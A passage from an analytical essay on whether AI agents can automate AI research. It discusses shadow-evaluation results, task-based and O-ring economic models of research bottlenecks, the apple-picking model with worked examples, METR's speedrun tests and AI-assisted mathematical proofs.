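Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for 30% of such questions, the collaborators' median forecast, would still fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are more informative than the scores because they show the same mistakes on unrelated questions and, for the alarm, with a different model.

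The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They released both reviews and the detailed logs for the personality question so that others could check their judgement, but withheld the logs for the alarm question because the original paper on it was not yet public. Bias alone probably doesn't explain such low scores, especially as the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

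Time is a more serious concern, because the original papers took months of work and far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the main objections were about judgement. This reply is convincing for Opus 4.8 but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. This requirement may have pushed the alarm agent towards its overconfident negative result.

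Better models might do better on the shadow evaluations. The models that failed them, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were well behind the best available even on scored work. On Prime Intellect's speedrun, they closed 39% and 36% of the gap to the human record, less than half of what Fable 5 closed. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

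### What separates success from failure

All the clear successes had an automatic score, but a score alone isn't enough for agents to succeed. In the novelty session on the speedrun, agents had the same score and the same fast experiments as in the sessions that set records, but they could no longer use known methods, and they made no progress. We don't know how people would have done under the same rule in the same time, so this doesn't prove that agents are worse than people at coming up with new ideas.

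A precise score shows an agent whether a change worked, but the agent still has to think of the right change. In the post-training results, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official model at function calling but fell well short of it at competition maths, which has exact answers and is just as easy to grade.

How quickly feedback arrives probably also matters. Autoresearch could try hundreds of changes in two days because each took five minutes. An agent with ten hours for post-training gets only a few serious attempts. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that this is why pre-training, the long first stage of training a large model, is hard for agents, since testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. But none of these tests varied feedback time alone. Slow feedback also doesn't explain the shadow evaluations well, because the agents rejected their best ideas within hours and had days left to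 test them properly.

That leaves the openness of the question, which creates at least two difficulties. The first is deciding what would count as an answer. The alarm question could easily have been a scored task if someone had chosen the datasets and a measure of accuracy in advance, but the agent had to choose them itself and chose badly. The second is deciding what to do when an approach fails. On a speedrun, the agent can go back to the last recipe that worked and change something else. With an open question, there may be no such recipe, so the agent has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak.

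Agents made that second mistake on scored tasks too. Weak models on the speedrun gave up on good ideas after one poor result, much as Opus 4.8 did with its hypotheses about the alarm. The best models had largely stopped doing this by August. If that improvement carries over, newer models may avoid some of the failures in the shadow evaluations, even if agents still struggle to choose what to measure.

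How much this would matter for AI companies depends on how much of their research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on well-specified goals.

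## Why the tasks agents cannot do limit the whole of research

Open-ended questions could be a small part of an AI company's research and still limit the rest. A team that can run a thousand experiments a week gains little if nobody can tell which results to trust or what to try next. Economists study this problem with task-based models, in which a job consists of many tasks that all contribute to the result and machines can do only some of them.

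### Building the model

Recent models of AI research build on one that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones presented in a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth. As Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, machines gradually take over tasks from people at a pace set outside the model, while the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant. The tasks left to people can then slow the growth of the whole economy, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

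Benjamin Jones later narrowed the model to a single research budget. In his version, a laboratory divides its money between machines and people to get the most progress per dollar, and machines can be far better than people at some tasks. Tadepalli then applied the approach to AI research itself, modelling a company with a fixed research staff and a fixed amount of computing power for running agents. Better AI helps the company by increasing the share of tasks that agents can do, or by getting more agent labour out of the same chips.

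In Tadepalli's version, agents and people are interchangeable on the share α of tasks, so a task's output is simply the human labour plus the agent labour that goes into it. On the remaining tasks, agents contribute nothing. Because tasks are complements, the company should spread labour evenly within each group, since overstaffing one task gains less than understaffing another loses. If people also leave the automated tasks to agents, research capacity follows the CES formula introduced earlier:

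$$R=\left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the agents' term shrinks towards zero as X grows. Only the human term remains, and capacity approaches a ceiling:

$$\bar{R}=\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}=L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

No amount of agent labour can raise research capacity above this level. That requires more people, or agents that can do more of the tasks.

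### A worked example

Let L = 1 stand for a company's whole research staff, so that X = 10 means ten times as much agent labour as human labour. If agents can do half of all tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

$$R=\frac{1}{\alpha^2/X+(1-\alpha)^2/L}=\frac{4}{1/X+1}$$

The last two columns of the table give marginal products, meaning the extra capacity per unit of labour from a small addition.

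| Agent labour X | Research capacity R | Marginal product of human labour | Marginal product of agent labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 3.31 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 0.0004 |

Raising agent labour from 1 to 3 adds one unit of capacity, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only about a third of a unit, and capacity never exceeds 4.

Meanwhile, human labour becomes more valuable. Its marginal product is R²(1 − α)²/L², or R²/4 here, so it rises from 1 towards 4. With X = 100, a 1% larger staff would raise capacity by nearly 1%, while 1% more agent labour would raise it by about 0.01%. A company with plenty of agents could therefore still want researchers, and might want them more than before.

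Staff growth at AI companies fits this prediction, though it is a weak test. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, but that figure includes everyone at the company, not only researchers, and a company with fast-growing revenue might hire for many other reasons.

The ceiling is 4 because capacity doubles twice. The first doubling is an example of Amdahl's law from computing. If a program spends half its time on one part, and that part becomes infinitely fast, the whole program runs twice as fast. The second doubling happens because researchers move the hours they used to spend on automated tasks to the human-only tasks, which then get twice as much labour.

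That second doubling assumes that every researcher is equally good at every task. An engineer who no longer has to debug training runs may not be good at choosing research directions. If none of the freed labour could move to the remaining tasks, agents could at most double the company's research.

### When agents are spread too thinly

The limit set by the tasks agents cannot do matters most when agents are abundant. When agents are scarce, a company may be unable to run enough of them, even if they can do most tasks.

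Suppose agents supply X = 3 units of labour in total and people supply L = 1. If agents can do 75% of tasks, agents and people each supply 4 units of labour per task, and capacity is 4. Suppose a new model can then do 90%. If people left all of those tasks to agents, the agents would supply only 3.3 units for each, while people would supply 10 for each of the rest. Capacity would fall to about 3.6, even though agents could do more of the tasks.

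The company can avoid this by sending some people back to tasks that agents can do. In this case, 60% of the staff should return, so that every task again gets 4 units. Sending people back helps whenever α is above the threshold X/(L + X), which Tadepalli calls α\*.

The company keeps its researchers above α\* because it lacks the computing power to replace them, and below α\* because they can do things that agents can't.

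It is hard to tell which side of the threshold AI companies are on. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent-workday were worth a full researcher's day on tasks that agents can do, α\* would be about 76%. If it were worth a fifth of that, α\* would be about 38%. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research work. This is below both figures, which suggests that agents' missing skills limit research more than a shortage of chips does. But the estimate comes from a different company than the workday ratio, and agents may be able to lead more work than they currently do.

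Jones and Tonetti assume that people never take back an automated task. That assumption is reasonable for their data, which cover decades of farming and manufacturing, but less so for an AI company that might run short of chips for a few months.

Tadepalli also counts only the computing power that runs agents. Training and testing new models takes computing power too, and a shortage of it could hold research back even if agents could do every task.

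### Better agents or more tasks

In Benjamin Jones's model, AI can speed up research by becoming more productive at the tasks it already does or by taking on new ones. How much each helps depends on how strong the bottlenecks are.

In Jones's main example, bottlenecks are as strong as in the worked example above (σ = 0.5). Machines of all kinds do half of research tasks and account for a third of the budget. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. The speedup would be the same if they instead took over every human task, but with no greater advantage over people than they have now.

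Research speeds up much more if machines both become more productive and take over more human tasks. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could go 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it could go 225 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, machines have to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks, even if they are infinitely productive. If they took over 60%, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if they took over 80%, about ten times.

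So once agents are very good at what they do, learning a new task is more useful than getting better at an old one. These numbers are for research in general, where machines include microscopes and particle accelerators. Jones expects the possible gains to be much larger in fields such as software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive. AI research is close to software design in this respect, but it also depends on experiments that take time and computing power.

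### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because output depends most on whichever task is scarcest. They estimate that if the US private business sector had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving its existing machines, it would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate supports Benjamin Jones's point about extending machines to new tasks, but it is shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to judge how fast tasks had become automated. If automation was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines' and people's productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

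Their data on computers, which don't depend on ChatGPT, show that chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of private business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Businesses used far more computing, but its price fell so much that they spent a smaller share of their income on it. In the worked example, agents' share of the value of research (their marginal product times their quantity, divided by capacity) likewise falls from 50% to 1% as X rises from 1 to 100.

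In research, for example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test (Charles Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). The division of labour at OpenAI and Anthropic is similar.

How much weak links limit output also depends on whether labour can move to them. With σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti find that infinitely productive machines on a third of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, would raise output by 50%. For the same share of tasks and the same σ, Benjamin Jones finds a 125% gain in research. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the other tasks fixed, while Benjamin Jones lets the laboratory shift money towards them.

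*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's large ones to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. I think weak links clearly exist in AI research, but how long they will last is much less clear. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 100, and the company would be far more likely to run out of agents than to reach that ceiling.

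### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In the cases so far, more labour on a task has always produced more of it, but some tasks go wrong in ways that extra labour can't fix. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 covers such tasks. According to *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015), the theory was inspired by the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a single failed seal led to the loss of the space shuttle.

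In an O-ring model, the value of the result is the product of the quality of every task. Ten tasks at 99% quality give a result worth about 90% of a perfect one. If one of them drops to 50%, the result drops to about 46%, even though the other nine are still at 99%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use this structure to study what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker can then spend more time on the others, which they call the "focus" mechanism. For example, a researcher might have eight hours for four tasks that each take four hours to do perfectly. With two hours each, every task reaches half quality, and the result is worth 0.5⁴, or about 6% of a perfect one. If an agent takes over one task and also does it at half quality, the researcher can spend about 2.7 hours on each of the other three, which raises the result to about 15%.

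A company therefore can't decide whether to automate a task by looking at that task alone. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating several tasks together may be profitable even when automating any one of them would not be, and that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial. They conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many people AI will displace.

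Tadepalli's model assumes that, within a task, an agent that does adequate work very cheaply is equivalent to one that does outstanding work. In an O-ring model, by contrast, twenty mediocre attempts at an experimental design do not add up to a good one. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on whether someone can easily pick the best attempt. On the nanoGPT speedrun, a score identifies the best attempt automatically, so thousands of cheap tries are useful. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score, so running more of them might just have produced more weak papers.

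Multiplication does not always create a ceiling. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, ideas and designs, and testing them. If AI made the design stage ten times as productive, science as a whole would become ten times as productive, even if the other stages did not improve. A product has a ceiling only if quality has a maximum, as it does when quality means the chance of getting a task right. Agrawal and colleagues still expect people to stay involved because they assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI over roughly the next ten years.

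Benjamin Jones suggests choosing between these models by asking whether progress in a field sped up enormously when one important task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for a large regression by hand would take an economist a lifetime. A computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. This seems to me a good reason to prefer a model with σ below 1 for research as a whole, even if quality multiplies within some parts of it.

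### How well the assumptions hold

These models are simple, and some of their assumptions are doubtful for AI research, most obviously that the list of tasks never changes. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarises a standard view in labour economics that automation takes existing tasks from workers, but innovation also creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. This has already happened to some extent at Anthropic, where agents wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

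New tasks can lower the ceiling. If using agents in the worked example creates extra checking that only people can do, equal to a tenth of the original list, human-only tasks grow from 0.5 to 0.6 of that list, and the ceiling falls from 4 to 1/0.6², or about 2.8. But agents can also make some human tasks unnecessary. If half of the original human-only tasks disappeared, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 16.

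Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed by defining each task very broadly. "Till the soil" has always been a task in farming, and a tractor is a new way of doing it. "Decide what to investigate" could be a similarly permanent task in research. But a list this broad can't show when one kind of human work replaces another.

Tadepalli also assumes that agents can either do a task or contribute nothing to it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) criticizes economic models in general for this assumption, because AI can do part of a task while a person does the rest. Epoch AI uses its scale from 0 to 5 for the same reason.

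Agents can raise the ceiling considerably by doing part of the work in the human-only tasks. Suppose they could do half of the work within each one. If the agent's half and the person's half are needed in fixed proportions, each researcher gets through twice as many tasks, and the ceiling in the worked example doubles to 8. If the halves are only as complementary as separate tasks are to each other, the effect is the same as raising α to 0.75, and the ceiling rises to 16. The ceiling therefore depends on how finely we divide the work into tasks, and nobody has a definitive way to do that.

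The formula holds σ constant, but the ease of replacing people probably changes with time and circumstances. Jones and Tonetti point out that σ describes how labour and machines substitute for each other only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. Over a longer period, a company short of researchers can also give agents borderline tasks it had kept for people, so agents replace people more easily than σ suggests. Tadepalli's model leaves this out because its α depends only on how advanced AI is, not on what people or agents cost. The formula also uses one σ for every pair of tasks, though running an experiment is surely more closely linked to analysing it than to writing documentation. These problems also make σ hard to estimate from company data.

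I would worry most about the assumption that research stays organised as it is now. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. Whether a company gives an agent one step or several in a row, a person has to check only the final output, so a longer chain doesn't need more checking, although it is more likely to fail.

For example, a researcher might need an hour to write a script, ten minutes to set up a run and an hour to plot the results. An agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and the researcher needs 15 minutes to check each attempt. The researcher would spend less time doing the middle step than checking the agent's work on it, which would take about 17 minutes on average, including repeats after failures. But if the researcher does that step and checks the agent's work on the other two, the whole job takes about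 43 minutes of the researcher's time. If the agent does all three steps and the researcher checks only the plots, it takes about 21 minutes, including repeats.

The share of tasks that a company gives to agents depends on how the tasks fit together as well as on what agents are good at. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on occupations and business processes. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance, and people were more likely to use it for a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. These are correlations from ordinary work, and the order of steps in the occupation data was a language model's guess, but the results also held for processes whose order practitioners had documented.

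Because of chains, steady improvements in AI can also have uneven effects. Small gains in an agent's reliability may change nothing until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and the company hands over several steps at once. Slow growth in α over the past year would therefore be weak evidence that it will grow slowly over the next.

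## Why agents find the easier improvements and then run out

In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, agents are limited by which improvements they can find, whereas task-based models limit the kinds of work they can do. The apple-picking model fits contests like the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents did every step themselves but found fewer and fewer changes that helped.

### The apple-picking model

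The model assumes that people can find every possible improvement to an algorithm. Agents find more improvements for the same money, but none that require ideas beyond a certain depth. The share of all possible improvements that an agent can find is called its reach, φ (phi).

Write x_H for spending on people and x_A for spending on agents. Let r_H and r_A be the rates at which a unit of spending on each finds improvements that are still on the tree. The share that nobody has found is then

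$$\text{remaining}=\varphi e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\varphi)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

The first term covers the easier improvements, which both people and agents can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find. The exponentials come from assuming that everyone searches at random, so each unit of spending yields a constant fraction of the improvements still within reach.

If a company spends only on agents, the first term shrinks towards zero and the remaining share falls towards 1 − φ. Running more agents makes the share fall faster but does not take it below 1 − φ.

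### When to switch from agents to people

A company should put its next dollar wherever it finds the most. Another unit of agent spending finds r_A times the low apples that remain. Another unit of human spending finds r_H times all the apples that remain, low and high. The two are equally good when

$$\varphi r_Ae^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}=r_H\left[\varphi e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\varphi)e^{-r_Hx_H}\right]$$

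Every term contains the factor for past human spending, so it cancels. Solving for agent spending gives the switching point:

$$x_A^*=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\left(\frac{\varphi(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\varphi)r_H}\right)$$

The company should spend up to this amount on agents and the rest of its budget on people. If φ times r_A is no greater than r_H, it should spend nothing on agents, because their speed doesn't make up for their limited reach.

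For example, suppose agents can find 60% of improvements (φ = 0.6) and search four times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 4, r_H = 1). The company should switch from agents to people when agent spending reaches about 0.376, which leaves 53% of improvements unfound. Spending another 0.376 on people would reduce that to 37%, compared with 43% if the company spent it on agents. Agents alone could never reduce it below 40%.

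| Total budget | Remaining, agents only | Remaining, people only | Remaining, agents up to 0.376, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 | 53% | 69% | 53% |
| 0.752 | 43% | 47% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 4% |

Agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as on RE-Bench. The two are level at a budget of about 0.87. Once the company has switched from agents to people, its saving from having used agents is fixed at about 0.25, whether its total budget is 1 or 100, because people alone would have needed to spend 0.63 to find what the agents found for 0.376.

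Faster or cheaper agents don't help much. If agents searched eight times as fast as people, the company would spend less on them (0.29) and 46% of improvements would remain at the switch, down from 53%. If their speed stayed the same but their reach rose to 0.8, only 27% would remain. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly through "greater task reach and reliability" rather than efficiency. METR also quotes Folkerts and colleagues, who think both are improving.

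### Three predictions

In the model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents. In the example, a new generation with a reach of 0.8 arrives when 53% of improvements remain. Agents become worth using again, reduce the remaining share to 27%, and then run out of improvements they can find. Afterwards, people still find the same fraction of what remains per unit of spending as before.

This is hard to check against overall progress in AI. Cunningham and Shetty expect that progress to look smooth even if agents run out of easier improvements, because companies release models often, constantly update the software around them, and also use AI to help people.

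The second prediction is that a second agent adds less than a second person, even when the first agent finds more than the first person. With 0.376 of spending each, the first agent finds 47% of all improvements and the second adds only 10%, while the first person finds 31% and the second adds 22%.

The third prediction is that the same agent could score very well or very badly depending on whether another agent has already worked on the problem. A common measure of an agent is its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. Cunningham and Shetty use the term loosely, for the amount of effort at which an agent and a person make equal progress, which is 0.87 in the example. If people have already worked on the problem, the horizon is still 0.87, because they have picked low and high apples in the same proportion. But if another agent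 has already worked up to the switching point, only a quarter of the remaining improvements are within a new agent's reach. The new agent works four times as fast, so it matches a person's rate of progress at the start, but it falls behind immediately and its horizon is zero.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could contribute about a week of professional work on a frontier algorithm, and in another place around a month. The week is close to an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged that an AI had made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task. Cunningham and Shetty say the month is based on "a very loose reading of the evidence". Both figures are rough guesses, and I wouldn't rely on either. They also apply to one problem at a time. At a week each, a company with a thousand separate programs to tune could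 gain a thousand weeks of work, or about 20 years, even if agents soon ran out of ideas on each one.

### Why one number cannot describe progress

The apple-picking model needs two numbers to describe the state of knowledge, the share of low apples left and the share of high ones.

Suppose two algorithms each have 53% of their improvements left. Agents did all the work on the first, so 13 of those percentage points are easy improvements and 40 are hard ones. People did all the work on the second, so 32 are easy and 21 are hard. Another 0.376 of agent spending would reduce the share left to 43% for the first algorithm and 28% for the second.

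In the task-based models, human labour becomes more valuable as agents multiply, but in this model agents don't make people more productive. A unit of spending on human research yields the same fraction of the remaining improvements whether or not agents have been at work, which is a smaller absolute amount if they have. Agents don't replace people either, because only people can find the harder improvements.

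For the easier improvements, though, agents and people are substitutes, which makes credit hard to divide. With a budget of 1.5 in the example, agents would have found 47% of all improvements alone with their share of the spending, and people would have found 68% with theirs. Together they found only 83%, less than the sum of 115%, because both could have found many of the same improvements. A company that credits each group with everything it could have found alone will count those improvements twice.

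### A direct test

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested the model more directly by giving six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent nanoGPT speedrun record. To compare them with people, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind every record. A 1% speedup seemed to take a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress.

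GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that persisted when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speedup of about 1.5%. Progress was typically quick at first and then nearly stopped, as the model predicts. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to merge, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

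The model's assumption that human effort brings a constant proportional return also held fairly well. METR found that a 1% speedup required about the same amount of labour when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. This evidence is weak because the estimates of effort are poor. For one record, the language model estimated 7 hours of work, but the contestant had spent about 40.

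The horizons are very uncertain. If a 1% speedup costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400. METR's setup also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The starting record already contained some work by agents, which according to the model should shorten the horizon.

I'd also be careful about saying the agents reached a ceiling. The three strongest were still improving slowly after thousands of dollars of spending, with roughly equal gains each time spending doubled. Under the apple-picking model, gains should shrink faster than that. At $10,000, it is hard to tell an agent whose progress is slowing from one that can't improve any further, but the difference would matter a lot to a company willing to spend $10 million.

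It is also unclear whether agents' ideas are shallower than people's. In April, METR (2026) classified the speedrun's first 77 records and rated the four with credited AI help as shallow or moderate. But it found them similar to a random sample of recent human records, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One of the four systems discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The human contestants had missed this, so people can overlook improvements that are easy for an agent to find.

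### Where the assumptions could fail

Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so their model assumes that agents have a limit without explaining it. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, concludes from the model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. That may be true, but the equation would be the same if agents were limited by short memory, bad prompts or caution about breaking the code.

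The model also assumes that agents search independently, so a new agent is as likely as the last to find any given low apple. In practice, even different AI models tend to find the same ideas, as they did in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, so a second agent would add even less than the model predicts.

People's searches aren't random either. If people knew which 40% of improvements were beyond the agents and could aim all their effort there, they might find them up to 2.5 times as fast. Agents would then make people more productive, as they do in the task-based models. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, and say it isn't clear whether this would significantly change the results, but I think it could change one of the main results.

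The apple model also treats improvements as independent, but improvements to an algorithm often interact. On the speedrun, for example, Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Cunningham and Shetty regard their model as a simplification of a search for the lowest point in a bumpy landscape, and suggest that agents are good at exploring nearby hills and valleys but worse at finding distant ones.

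The most important simplification may be that the tree has a fixed stock of apples. One human discovery can create many easy improvements. According to METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes account for about a 21-fold speedup on the speedrun, out of 31-fold in total. One of these changes was to adopt FlexAttention, a new software library, which cut training time by 30%. This was easy because somebody had already written the library.

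This can change the best way to spend money. Suppose agents have reached their switching point in the earlier example, and people then find a quarter of the remaining improvements. In the basic model, this leaves 10% of all improvements low and 30% high, and an extra dollar still finds as much whether it goes to agents or people. But suppose each high improvement that people find also brings another one within agents' reach. Then 20% are low and 20% are high, and agents find twice as much per dollar as people do. The company should go back to agents without waiting for a better AI model. People and agents would take turns, and each would need the other more than the basic model suggests.

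Reach may also rise quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* cites ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. Opus 4.8, the best performer in METR's test, scored 1.5%. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed. Although games aren't research, this jump suggests that an estimate of φ could be out of date within months.

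### Tao's plateau and the proofs that followed

Mathematics provides a longer test of whether agents run out of easier problems. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor puzzles to deep questions. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about fifty of them and that about six hundred were still open. He said AI had solved problems entirely on its own for about a month, but had then stopped doing so. Tao knew of three attempts to run the best models on every open problem at once, and none had produced another solution by AI alone.

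Nearly all of the fifty problems had attracted almost no earlier work. The answer typically combined an obscure technique with a known result. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, and so reach the tops of the lowest walls in a mountain range. The tools were bad at making the partial progress that lets people climb the higher walls. In systematic studies, AI solved perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems it tried, although the successes looked impressive on social media. Tao expected the next big advance in models might get over "a few more" of the walls.

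This matches the apple-picking model closely, and Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao in support of it. But in May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

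The autumn results went much further. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859.

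Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000, six of which were still open in August. If AI's success rate on those six had been 2%, the top of Tao's range, its chance of solving two or more would have been about 0.6%, even assuming they were no harder than an ordinary Erdős problem. Tao had foreseen that AI might get lucky on a prestigious problem, but luck is unlikely to explain both. Either AI had become able to solve much harder problems since March, or the earlier attempts had fallen well short of what it could already do.

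The apparent plateau in what models could solve may partly have been a limit on money and prompting. Running a model once on each of six hundred problems doesn't test what it could do with a large budget concentrated on one. Prompting also affected the results of two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. They found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe the problem was easier.

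Agents' reach could still be limited despite these results, because φ is a share of all problems, and solving the hardest ones doesn't mean solving most of them. In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. The list still had 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine published its article in August. Agents' reach may not follow the human order of difficulty, since they can solve a problem that no one had solved in 167 years while failing at ones that few people have tried.

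The apple-picking model also understates people's part in the Riemann proof, because it leaves out joint work between people and agents. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

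AI's discoveries also helped people make new ones. Mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks. Four of them then used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. The apple tree model leaves out this effect, because its agents only remove apples and never make the high ones easier for people to reach.

By September, Tao was warning that good open problems might become scarce because AI was using them up "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Six months earlier, it had been unclear whether AI could solve many more of them.

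### What carries over to AI research

AI companies should be cautious about expecting the same success in their own research, because a proof is unusually easy to check. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody had to understand the argument to know that it was correct. An attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Companies have no such program for checking whether a new training method will work on their next large model.

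The cost of tests affects the switching point because expensive tests shrink the agents' cost advantage without extending their reach. Suppose an idea takes $1,000 of a researcher's time or $10 of an agent's, and each needs the same number of ideas to find an improvement. If testing an idea costs $100, the totals are $1,100 and $110. Agents are then ten times as efficient, and are worth starting with even if they can find only a little over 10% of the improvements that people can. If a test costs $100,000, the totals are $101,000 and $100,010. Agents are then only 1% more efficient, and are worth starting with only if they can find about 99% of the improvements that people can.

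METR has found a similar pattern in practice. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents at AI companies could complete projects worth days or weeks of expert work when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

Easy testing isn't enough to speed up progress, however. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the pace of public discoveries across fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 39 in the first seven months of 2026, up from 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up somewhat. But METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running optimisation problems, including the nanoGPT speedrun and the chess program Stockfish, even though most of them are easy to test.

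METR suggests several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, models may be better suited to some fields, and AI companies may be keeping their own improvements secret. Secrecy could matter a great deal for AI training, because companies would least want to publish their most valuable improvements. A flat record can also change suddenly. The exponent of matrix multiplication, one of the seven series, measures how fast the amount of computation grows as the matrices get larger. It had barely moved since 2010 until OpenAI settled its exact value with an AI-generated proof in November.

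Some AI research doesn't require a giant training run. METR expects improvements in post-training, prompting and the efficiency of finished models to take fairly little compute to test. Even for pre-training, companies can try ideas on small models first. But the speedrun analysis cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If so, an agent that relies on small tests may discard some of the best ideas because they barely help small models.

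## How task length, errors and checking keep people involved

An agent may have every skill a task needs and still make a mistake, and longer tasks give it more chances to make one. Someone then has to notice the mistake and fix it, which gives companies a reason to employ people even if agents can do every kind of research.

### How METR measures task length

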